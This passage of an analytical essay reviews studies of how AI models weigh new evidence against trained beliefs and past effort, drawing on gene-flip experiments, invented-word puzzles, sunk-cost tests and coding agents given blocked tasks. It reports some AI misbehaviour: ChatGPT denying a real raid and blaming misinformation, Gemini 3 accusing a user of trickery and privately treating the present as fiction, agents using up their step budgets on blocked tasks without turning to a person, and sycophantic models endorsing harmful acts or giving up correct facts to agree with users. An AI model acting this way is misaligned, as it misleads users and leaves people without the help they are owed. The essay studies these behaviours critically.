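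The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the agents' rigidity. With PECAM1 deleted, an agent forced to pick one of four genes can reasonably rule out the other three, which are well-known markers of other cells. When Zhang and Li offered the option "the provided data are insufficient", Claude agents earned less than half as much credit for repeating the original answer after a withdrawal. The flips are a better test because the flipped data support a definite alternative. The Claude models followed the flipped data in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

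Even keeping the original answer after a flip can be reasonable. Suppose an analyst is 99.9 per cent sure that PECAM1, not PAX7, marks endothelial cells, and thinks that one file in a hundred contains an error that would make PAX7 look like the marker instead. Such a file is about a hundred times as likely if the analyst is wrong about the biology as if the analyst is right. Seeing one therefore reduces the odds in favour of PECAM1 from 999:1 to about 10:1, so the analyst should still answer PECAM1, with 91 per cent confidence, and warn that the file may be wrong.

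When the agents kept the original answer, they usually gave no such warning and did not mention a conflict, although they reported that the data fully supported the answer in only 13 per cent of those runs. If they were suspicious of odd data, they would also be more likely to follow flips that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. They followed these in 67 per cent of runs, only slightly more than the overall 61 per cent.

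Zhang and Li then replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in the ten questions about genes. Accuracy without the data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data barely changed. The agents now followed flips in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent. So the agents could do the analysis, but recognisable names had kept them from following it. Hiding the names also removes any reason to find a swap suspicious, so this test alone can't show how much of the earlier resistance was unreasonable. Together with the missing warnings and the ordinary-looking flips, though, it is fairly good evidence that some of that resistance was unreasonable.

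Ordinary scoring would hide the problem. The benchmark grades against the original answer, so in nearly nine cases out of ten, a run that followed the flipped data scored lower than one that ignored them. Language models that judged the agent's work alongside the official answer produced much the same result. A persistent AI delegate could therefore pass every test for years by recalling what it learned in training. Recall and analysis give different answers only once the facts change, and an answer key written before then would penalise the delegate for following the new evidence.

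### Results that agents gathered and did not use

In Zhang and Li's study, the experimenters supplied the contrary evidence, but agents can also neglect results they have gathered themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying the ions in an unknown solution.

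Claude Sonnet 4.5 then annotated the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did. It labelled each step by type, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and marked which steps drew on which others. In 68 per cent of traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In 71 per cent it never updated a belief, and in 26 per cent it revised one because evidence had refuted it.

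The 68 per cent is a share of traces, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored 68 per cent of their evidence. The rate was highest, at 82 per cent, in tasks where the agent mainly carries out a known procedure, and lowest, at 60 per cent, in tasks that require testing hypotheses. A routine result that confirms a procedure is working may need no response, and a trace with no updated belief is a failure only if something in it called for an update. An agent may also use a result without writing that it did. The annotator was one of the three models under test.

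In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the annotations, Ríos-García and colleagues inserted part of an earlier successful run into an agent's context before it began. In procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning model, one or two good steps were enough to improve performance. In identifying ions and working out molecular structures, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. Agents given much less of the run already had useful evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion from it.

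None of this isolates beliefs acquired in training, since an agent may form a hypothesis during the run and then neglect evidence against it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) excludes training as the source of the belief by using puzzles about invented things, with names such as Kitylu and Deraw. A puzzle might state that Kitylus normally glow and that Deraw is a Kitylu, then ask whether Deraw glows. Later turns add facts one at a time. Some support the conclusion, while others, such as an exception for Deraw, defeat it. The rules determine the right answer at every turn.

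They compared the model's accuracy when it had just answered yes and a new fact supported the claim with its accuracy when the new fact defeated the claim. They used the difference to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. In the puzzles about general rules and exceptions, the gap was 94 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 67 for Qwen3-32B and only 8 for Gemma-4-12B. GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5 per cent of the defeating facts.

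Some models answered that a claim still held even though they labelled a new fact as weakening it. After each new fact, Sadhu and colleagues asked whether the claim still held, and then whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the claim, but correctly answered whether the claim still held only 20 per cent of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85 and 15 per cent.

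The gap can reflect more than confirmation bias. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, so it would get the largest possible gap without treating the two kinds of evidence differently. Gemma-4-31B's recognition of the defeating facts also depended on the order of the questions. Its success at labelling them fell from 97 to 26 per cent when Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the fact first. Letting a model reason at length before answering can greatly reduce the gap. Qwen3-32B's gap shrank from 67 points to about 1 with its thinking mode on, but GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points.

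Because the words were invented, training could not have taught the models anything about Kitylus. They stuck to their own earlier answers, so a model can resist evidence even when it has no prior belief from training.

### Models that moved too far

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had five models carry out a series of searches, each for the best option among hundreds or thousands, such as the combination of catalyst components, solvent and temperature that makes a reaction work best. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In each of ten rounds, the tested model proposed a small batch of experiments and received the results from a table of real measurements. A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how likely the tested model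 thought each ingredient was to be part of the best combination.

Akke and colleagues then compared how far these beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the movement removed. For a yes-or-no claim held with confidence p, the usual way to measure uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at one half, and the usual way to measure movement is the squared change in p. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the two are equal on average:

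E[(p_after − p_before)²] = E[p_before(1 − p_before) − p_after(1 − p_after)]

Suppose someone's confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5. The movement is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but the uncertainty ends where it began, at 0.25. One such sequence could happen by chance. If movement regularly exceeds the reduction in uncertainty, the person is reacting too strongly to each piece of news.

All five models changed their beliefs too much on every dataset where Akke and colleagues could measure this. The researchers also found this using the Martingale Score, which they corrected for noise in the measured beliefs. The first batch of results shifted beliefs about three times as much as later batches did.

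The over-reaction did not depend on how much chemistry the models could recognise. They over-reacted when they saw the real names of the ingredients, when they mostly saw generic labels with chemical properties, and when they saw only unrelated words such as types of car and tree. Although the models over-reacted overall, they still held a few preferences too firmly despite the data. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best available ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal in a catalyst. When the task named the protein TrpB, GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids, which are worse than average in that task.

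Over-reacting to early results can narrow a model's search. The models kept proposing experiments close to those already in their context, even though exploration came up in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces. When Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results and let a model learn from them only through a statistical tool, it chose less familiar experiments. A model that gives too much weight to its first results may keep testing similar options and never collect the evidence that would correct it. This could look like attachment to an old theory.

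*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. The paper's system searches datasets for surprising findings. It measures surprise by repeatedly asking a language model whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the results of an experiment. A note from February 2026 describes a test of whether the model could combine its prior with new evidence unaided. GPT-4o's average belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it saw 25 supporting facts and 25 contradicting ones, the figure fell to 0.51, about what it would be if the model had started with no opinion. The researchers' formula, which pools the model's answers from before and after the evidence, gave 0.74.

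It's hard to say how large this error was, because 0.74 isn't the only defensible answer. The formula's equal weighting of the earlier and later answers is a choice. If the two sets of facts cancelled out exactly, Bayes' rule would leave the belief at 0.96. But if a strong predictor would seldom produce as many as 25 contrary facts, an even split is evidence against the claim and would justify a large fall. The wording may also have led the model to set its prior aside, since the system's standard prompt calls for a judgement "based on the available evidence from prior experiments". The check covered one hypothesis and an old model, so it is best read as an example of evidence in the context overriding a confident prior, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

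Newer models can learn from experimental results well enough to compete with human researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The study measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

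A model that regularly ignored its results would be unlikely to do so well on TasteVal. But TasteVal doesn't measure beliefs, and its designers chose problems with no published solutions, so the models had learned few settled answers that their results could contradict. The same model, Opus 5.5, followed flipped biological data in only 59 per cent of runs. Evidently, a model can be good at investigating new problems and still not reliably accept results that contradict a textbook.

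### Events after the training data ended

A chatbot can deny an event that happened after its training. In January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked ChatGPT about the raid. It answered "That didn't happen" and went on to suggest that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media could cause confusion. Gary Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity, an AI search service, also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

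*Wired* called such errors "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had learned from data that ended in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* disputes this explanation. If the training cutoff were the real obstacle, every answer would have been out of date, but researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found that some were not. The chatbots could search the web for later news, so the errors depended partly on whether they searched.

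Without a search, ChatGPT had no news of the raid, but that does not justify its flat denial. Although training data that end in September 2024 are good evidence that Maduro was in power then, they are very weak evidence about an event sixteen months later. The reasonable answer would have been that, without a search, there was no way to tell whether the raid had happened. The expert who assumed that 1,100 trials all reflected the same underlying rate made a similar error. Blaming misinformation was also a mistake, because any true report of the raid could then count as more misinformation.

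Google's Gemini 3 at first rejected evidence that the year was 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model without an internet connection that November, shortly before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its training data ended in 2024, and its replies accused Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year* reports that repeated attempts at proof failed. Once the model could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

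The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes another case in which the model did not accept the date. According to a summary of its reasoning quoted in the post, the model treated 2025 as part of a "purely fictional scenario" while editing a newsletter about recent events. It made the edits without disputing the date, so its disbelief appeared only in the reasoning.

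Some caution towards Karpathy was reasonable, because a user can make up evidence and a model without internet access has no way to check it. Gemini 3's starting belief about the date was much harder to defend. People always use a model after its training has finished, often for a year or more, so it should expect the current date to be later than anything in its training data. Gemini 3 finally accepted what Karpathy had told it when it found the same information through search, a source he did not control.

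### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in their conclusions, in where the model's belief came from, and in how the contrary evidence reached the model.

| Study or case | Source of the belief | Form of the evidence | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | Training, on familiar biology | Raw data to analyse | Too little change |
| Sadhu and colleagues | The model's earlier answer | Stated facts, with consequences to work out | Too little change |
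| Akke and colleagues | General chemical knowledge, then early results | Measurements from each round | Too much change |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Training, on a familiar claim | Facts labelled as for or against | Probably too much change |
| Gemini 3 and the year | Training | A user's proofs, then a web search | Too little change until the search |

Familiarity has the best experimental support, because Zhang and Li changed the gene names and kept the evidence the same. It also fits the biochemistry study reasonably well, where Akke and colleagues found that their models had learned about the general kind of experiment but apparently not which combination was best, so there was no memorised answer for the results to overturn. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o dropped a very familiar claim about health as soon as it saw mixed evidence, and several models in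 DERELAB kept claims about things that don't exist.

The difference may partly arise because GPT-4o saw a list of facts that plainly supported or contradicted the claim, while the agents in Zhang and Li's study had to calculate a statistic, notice what it implied and choose it over an answer they already had. Yet when the gene names were replaced with codes, the same agents did the same calculation and followed the result 93 per cent of the time. The agents' difficulty therefore seems to come from having an answer that competes with the analysis, rather than from working out the evidence.

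The Gemini case suggests that trust in the source matters too, though a single conversation can't show how much. A web search and a user's word deserve different weight, as do a clean data file and one whose labels seem swapped. None of these experiments varied the source's reliability while keeping the subject and the evidence the same. DERELAB includes sources of different rank, but it states the ranking as a rule of the puzzle, whereas a delegate would have to judge for itself which reports to trust.

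Another explanation, from Akke and colleagues, is that models drift towards their existing view when they only reason, as the Martingale Score results suggest, but over-react when new data arrive. Zhang and Li's findings don't fit this explanation, because their agents often kept the old answer despite having new data.

A simpler possibility is that models are bad at weighing a prior against evidence and tend to go with whichever is more prominent. GPT-4o's 0.51 is what the mixed facts alone would suggest, as if its earlier confidence had no effect. An agent that answers PECAM1 from a file in which PAX7 has the right profile may be doing the opposite and following its prior. If so, a model would look stubborn when a famous name prompts a familiar answer and easily swayed when the evidence fills its context. Testing this conjecture would require giving the same model familiar and unfamiliar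 versions of a claim, with weak and strong evidence from good and bad sources, and recording its confidence each time. As the evidence got stronger, the model's confidence would change gradually if it weighed the two properly and abruptly if it switched between them.

Training leaves models with some beliefs that resist evidence as an old expert's might, but the resistance is much less uniform than "long-settled priors" suggests. It can disappear when a name changes or when the model runs a search. Biologists who found PAX7 marking blood vessels might well have trusted the textbook too, but none of these studies gave senior human experts the same contrary evidence, so they cannot show whether the models are more rigid than the people they might replace.

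The operator of a persistent AI delegate could at least test for the problem. If the delegate is comparing two blood-pressure drugs, the operator can give it the same trial data with the drug names replaced by codes. A different recommendation would show that the names had affected its judgement. The operator would then need to find out whether the delegate knew something relevant about the drugs that the trial had missed, or was repeating what most of its training text had said.

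## Sunk investment and the cost of starting again

An expert can accept the evidence for a new theory and still keep working with the old one. It is a mistake to do so because of time or money already spent. But it can be sound to consider how long a new method takes to learn, since someone close to retirement may not have enough time left to benefit. People often fail to distinguish these two reasons when they attribute the choice to the decades an expert has invested.

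Psychologists call it the sunk-cost fallacy when people continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the project 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a plane that did the same thing and was faster and cheaper to run. 85 per cent of people said they would still spend the last 10 per cent of the budget. When the company had spent nothing on the idea, only 17 per cent said they would invest.

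In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing investment when they had chosen it themselves, a tendency researchers call escalation of commitment. Students playing a financial executive divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had received an earlier investment. Those who had made that investment themselves and then saw it do badly gave the division about $13 million. The other groups gave it less than $10 million.

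### Fifteen years to break even

Suppose retraining costs a scientist three years' output, and the new method then yields 20 per cent more each year. If the scientist's current output counts as 1 a year, switching pays when

0.2 × T > 3, so T > 15

where T is the number of working years left in which to use the new method. A scientist with thirty such years gains six years' output for a cost of three. One with ten years gains only two, and so loses a year's output by switching. If retraining means stopping work completely for three years, those years also come out of the remaining career, and the scientist needs more than 18 years from the day the retraining begins.

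On these figures, a 55-year-old scientist who plans to retire at 65 is right not to retrain. The scientist may agree that the new method is better, so refusing to retrain is not belief rigidity.

A scientist deciding whether to learn a new method can reasonably consider how many working years remain in which to use it. The sunk-cost fallacy is staying with the old method because of the time already spent on it. In principle, researchers could separate the two by comparing scientists of the same age who had spent different amounts of time on the old method. But those who had spent longer on it would usually be more skilled at it, and that skill is a legitimate reason to hesitate before switching.

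The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko (1996) showed why in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*. In their model, a worker becomes more productive with a technology by learning how best to use it. A better technology has a higher ceiling, but only part of the worker's knowledge carries over. If the old technology's ceiling is 1, the expected output in the next period is:

- Staying: 1 − x − s
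- Switching: γ × (1 − αx − e − s)

x measures the worker's uncertainty about how to use the old technology, and s measures the random variation that nobody can remove. The new technology is γ times as productive as the old one. It retains a share α of the old uncertainty and adds new uncertainty e.

With γ = 1.2, α = 0.5, s = 0.1 and e = 0.3, an expert who knows the old technology perfectly (x = 0) would produce 0.90 by staying with it and 0.72 by switching. A beginner with x = 0.5 would produce 0.40 by staying and 0.42 by switching. If both look only one period ahead, as workers do in the simplest version of the model, only the beginner switches. With practice, the beginner's output rises towards 1.08 and overtakes the expert's, which remains at 0.90.

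The expert's mistake here is to be short-sighted. If the expert switched, practice would raise output to 0.99 in the second period and 1.03 in the third, and by then total output would exceed what staying would have produced. So an expert should switch with three periods left but stay with only two. Past investment rightly affects this choice because the skill it produced is still useful. To detect the sunk-cost fallacy, an experiment needs past spending that left nothing of value, as in Arkes and Blumer's story of the outclassed plane.

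### What an indefinite term changes

A persistent AI delegate has no retirement date, so it lacks one good reason for staying with an old method. But a new method may not last long enough to make up for the output lost in switching. Suppose switching loses three years' output and then adds 0.2 years' output annually, so that breaking even takes fifteen years. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that something better will replace the new method, the delegate can expect to use it for about ten years and gain only two years' output. Valuing early benefits above late ones has a similar effect. At a yearly discount rate of r, a gain of 0.2 a year for ever is worth 0.2/r today, which exceeds the loss of 3 only if r is below about 6.7 per cent.

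The developer, not the model, usually pays for retraining, and the institution that relies on the model pays to test the new version and adjust its own procedures. The developer can spread its cost over many users. If fifty copies of a model each produce an extra 0.2 of a year's output annually, together they make up three years' lost output in less than four months, whereas fifty human experts would each have to retrain. The cost of testing is harder to share, because a health service that lets a model choose its drugs needs to know how the new version handles that service's own patients and rules.

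Jovanovic and Nyarko's argument therefore applies to the institution as well. Over the years, its staff learn which mistakes the old version tends to make and how to catch them. A new version will make different mistakes, so some of that skill is lost when the institution switches. An institution could sensibly keep an outdated version for the same reason that an expert keeps an outdated technique, even if it didn't depend on the system in any other way.

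Putting a new trial report in the delegate's context is much cheaper than retraining, and sometimes it is enough. But Zhang and Li's agents often kept a textbook answer when the data they were given favoured another, so an institution would have to check that adding the report had worked.

### Four studies of one model

A language model has not invested years in a career, but it was trained on text written by people who have, and it might have picked up their errors about sunk costs. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested this by adapting Staw's experiment for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, in four studies with 6,500 trials in total.

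The first study, with 2,000 trials, followed Staw's experiment most closely. In half of the trials, o4-mini chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In the rest, a predecessor had made the first choice. After a bad outcome, the model gave an average of $4.65 million to a division it had chosen itself and $5.18 million to one that a predecessor had chosen. After a good outcome, the figures were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. So the model cut funding to failing divisions, and it cut slightly more when it had chosen the division itself, the reverse of what Staw found in people.

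In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and was now proposing what to do next. It never supported putting more money into a failing division. Barkett and colleagues see this as sound cost-benefit reasoning, but the other results fit that explanation poorly. The model supported only 12.6 per cent of proposals to move money away from a failing division, but 85.8 per cent of proposals to move it away from a successful one. An adviser guided by performance would have been more willing to move money away from the failing division. The study is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, even though it shows no sign of escalation.

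In the third study's 500 trials, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials when they decided jointly as peers, compared with 46.2 per cent when one had sole authority and the other only advised. This matters for an institution that delegates to several agents, because it might expect a second opinion to correct the first.

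The paper's figures for this study are inconsistent, however. It reports that the consumer products division received an average share of 0.462 of the money under the hierarchy, 0.992 among peers and 0.487 overall. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The two group figures match the escalation rates exactly, which suggests a copying error, so it is unclear how much money the pairs gave to the failing division. The study also didn't test a single model in the same format. Its results therefore suggest that peers escalate more than a hierarchy does, but they can't show how much of the escalation came from discussion.

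In the last 2,000 trials, Barkett and colleagues had o4-mini play a vice-president of finance who had championed one of two divisions for more than twenty years. That division was declining while the other improved. The model had $50 million to divide between them and gave the declining division 68.95 per cent on average, and at least 60 per cent in almost every trial.

### Playing the long-serving executive

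This looks like the attachment people attribute to senior experts, but the executive character had much more at stake than a long career. The prompt tied the character's stock options to the failing division, put their job and reputation at risk, and added a divorce and a child's college fees. It also had the model weigh sunk costs and its professional legacy.

The stock options are a particular problem because more investment might raise the value of the shares, which gives the executive a selfish reason to support the division that has nothing to do with past spending. All the pressures appeared in every trial, so the study cannot show which mattered. Barkett and colleagues compared the average allocation with an even split of the money, but they needed to compare it with the choices of an executive who faced the same two divisions without the pressures.

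The model may simply have acted as a reader would expect its character to act. There is separate evidence that models sometimes do this. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which planted participants all give the same wrong answer to an easy question. The model never followed the group when the prompt did not mention Asch, but did so 83.3 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes stating the right answer and then overriding it. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that models copied a human preference for one currency over another, but did so less when copying cost them more.

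Naming the experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect, though. Bose tested for one in 12 conditions, which varied the label, the story and the model's assigned personality. Past investment never shifted the rate at which the model chose to continue by more than 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. But the task stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right answer easy to find. Each personality was also only one sentence long and gave the model nothing to lose. So these results don't rule out role-play in the case of the executive, whose character was far more detailed.

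The failing division would receive the money whether the cause was role-play or attachment. An operator might have ordinary reasons to give an AI delegate a job title, a history and a set of past decisions to stand by. To find out whether these affect its choices, researchers would need to add them one at a time and, in some trials, tie the stock options to the successful division.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model designed to return quick choices and probabilities instead of text, on Arkes and Blumer's original task and an edited version. All 2,000 answers were against investing, but past spending raised the probability that Jev gave to investing from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent in the original task, and from 0 to about 9 per cent in the edited one. A shift this small could still change a closer decision, or affect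 software that uses the probabilities directly.

The effect was small in an older model too. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a score of 0.12 for escalation of commitment, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no bias.

### Agents with work of their own

All of these experiments use a few paragraphs to describe an investment. An agent on a long task builds up a real record of searches and failed attempts, which is closer to the investment a persistent delegate would have made.

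Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether such a record makes agents persist with a failing approach. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, with questions that an agent could answer only by linking four documents. Before the agent began, they filled its context with ten searches. In one version, these searches followed an unproductive trail. In the other, they had the same format and nearly the same length but concerned neutral documents. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

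The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of the nine models tested. The drop was 63.5 percentage points in Qwen3-Next and between 3.6 and 17.4 points in the other seven, including 15 in Claude Opus 5. Every model except Qwen3-Next switched in every trial after the neutral history, so the length of the history alone had little effect.

This resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, but Xiao and Yu detected no effect of ownership. When they described identical failed searches as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's notes, the agents switched about equally often. Staw's students increased their commitment mainly when the failing choice was their own. The agents seem to have continued whatever search was in their context. Part of the effect may come from the instruction to continue "from where you left off", which an agent with a dead-end history could read as a request to continue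 the same search.

Xiao and Yu also ran an exploratory version in which rigged search results led the agents into the dead end through their own work. Many runs ended before the agent reached a search that wasn't rigged. In the runs that reached one, agents switched at least 78 per cent of the time in nine of the ten models, and 49 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5. Most agents therefore left the dead end when they had the chance, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the wasted work affected them.

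Failed work can do harm even when an agent has no attachment to it. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, *The Cost of Failure (2026)* found that leaving failed actions in an agent's context lowered its later performance by more than the added length could explain. An operator could delete those actions, which isn't possible with a human expert's memories, but the agent might then try them again because it would have no record that they had failed.

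A fishing game provides better evidence that models can stick too long to a goal they have chosen themselves. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had players fill nets with one kind of animal. On each turn the player sees how many crabs, octopuses and fish are on offer. Switching animals forfeits whatever is already in the net, so carrying on is often right, but the offers sometimes change so much that starting again is better.

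Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This figure is zero for a perfect player, and higher figures mean too much persistence. The table includes Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments.

| Player | Advantage needed before switching | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
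| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it switched animals too rarely for the calculation, only once in each of 10 runs out of 40. These are 2025 models, and the human results were public, so Gemini may have learned the human pattern in training. Still, the game is a reason for caution about tests that ask a model directly about past spending, because a model might recognise the sunk-cost fallacy in a familiar question yet persist too long in a task that doesn't mention it.

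Agents also persist because they don't detect their errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people check and label 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7, half were past recovery by about step 12, and half showed an outward sign of failure by about step 16. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that the most common mistake on long tasks was an overall strategy that could not work, and that agents rarely caught and corrected their first error. An agent that hasn't seen the evidence of failure is not ignoring it, so these cases call for better checks during the run.

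AI agents often keep working on a task after they have seen evidence that they cannot complete it without help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks and then blocked the repairs, for example by making the files impossible to edit. They tested eight models over 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. When only outside help could remove the block, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6 per cent of runs, typically within the first ten steps. They still used up all their steps in about a third of runs.

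Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' persistence to training that rewards them for completing tasks. When the agents were given a tool for handing the problem to a person, along with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. The agents faced the same blocks in both versions, so attachment to past effort is a poor explanation for such a large fall. A better explanation is that they had kept going because they had no accepted way to stop. A persistent delegate trained to complete its tasks could continue a failing policy for the same reason, even if it gave no weight to the effort already put into it.

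## Reputation and the wish to please

An expert with nothing invested in an old method may still defend it to protect their reputation. Suppose a senior doctor has recommended the same blood-pressure drug for years and now privately thinks a rival is better. Switching would help patients, but it would also suggest that the earlier recommendations were poor. A doctor who wants to seem competent might therefore keep recommending the old drug. The doctor's private view has changed, so this is not belief rigidity, but it has the same effect on patients.

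### Why a manager with a record changes too little

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) showed how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. In the paper's model, a manager repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project of uncertain value, and receives new private information between decisions. More capable managers get more accurate information. Observers can't see a manager's ability, so they infer it from how the manager's decisions change over time.

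An invented example shows what observers would look for. Suppose the project's value is typically about £10 million above or below zero. An able manager's readings of that value are typically off by £5 million, and a weaker manager's by £20 million. Both start from an estimate of zero and update honestly by Bayes' rule. The table gives the typical size of each change in their estimates, in millions of pounds.

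| After which reading | Able manager | Weaker manager |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Third | 1.8 | 3.1 |

A big first move is a sign of ability, because a manager with accurate information should give it a lot of weight. After that, an able manager is already close to the truth and has little left to correct, so big later moves are a sign of low ability.

Managers who know this have a reason to distort their decisions. Early on they exaggerate what they have learned. Moving away from the starting estimate doesn't make them look wrong, because it was never their own judgement. Later, changing course means admitting that an earlier choice was wrong, so they change less than their information justifies. An honest manager is at a disadvantage even if observers understand all this, because observers who expect exaggeration will take an honest first move as a sign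 of lower ability. Prendergast and Stole found that the pattern arises purely from observers learning about competence, whatever the shape of the manager's rewards.

In this model, caution grows with the length of a person's record rather than with their age. A sixty-year-old who has just taken over the project would exaggerate, while a thirty-five-year-old who had run it for ten years would be too cautious. The geologists who backed continental drift before 1966 fit the model badly, because they changed sides despite their long records.

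Admitting a mistake can also improve a reputation. *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) models an expert who gives an early report and a final one before the truth comes out. The expert gains most from being right both times and least from being wrong both times, so repeating the first report is a gamble. If abler experts' information improves faster, they trust their later information and are willing to change their minds, while weaker experts are more tempted to gamble on repeating themselves. In that case, changing one's mind signals talent when the decision depends heavily on accuracy. One of Li's examples is a politician who has started a war and must decide, as new information arrives, whether to continue it.

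Li also considered how to ask for advice. Requesting only a final report removes the expert's motive to appear consistent, but it loses what the expert knew at the start. Requesting both the initial and final reports at the end does not recover that information, because the expert can give the final view twice.

Experiments support the basic idea. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) found that consistency was associated with skill, that other people valued it, and that this led people to act consistently. But people may try to be consistent even without an audience. In *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), people who had to write down a first estimate before getting more information ended up with less accurate beliefs. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this to an inner desire for consistency.

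### An audience with a short memory

A language model has no promotion to win, but its training can reward it for pleasing others. Developers commonly refine a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make similar high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that checks whether code works. Training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is mistaken. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, suggest that models learned to agree with users because human raters probably preferred agreeable answers.

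People who observe a manager remember last year's decision. A grader who sees one conversation at a time cannot check whether the model told somebody else the opposite. Training on that grader's ratings therefore gives the model little reason to protect a long public record, and instead encourages it to please whoever is present. An operator could still recreate the manager's incentive by counting every reversed decision as an error and retraining the model to reverse fewer decisions.

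Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, whether or not they are right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did (50 per cent in the 2025 preprint). When users described harmful conduct, including deceitful and illegal acts, the models endorsed it 47 per cent of the time (Stanford University, 2026).

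In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon a fact to agree with a user, which is different from approving of someone's behaviour. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek changed 12.1 per cent of its correct answers to match a false belief the user had stated, the highest rate of the three models tested. Reasoning did not always help. With it switched on, Qwen adopted the user's error in 56.1 per cent of the cases where it had first been uncertain.

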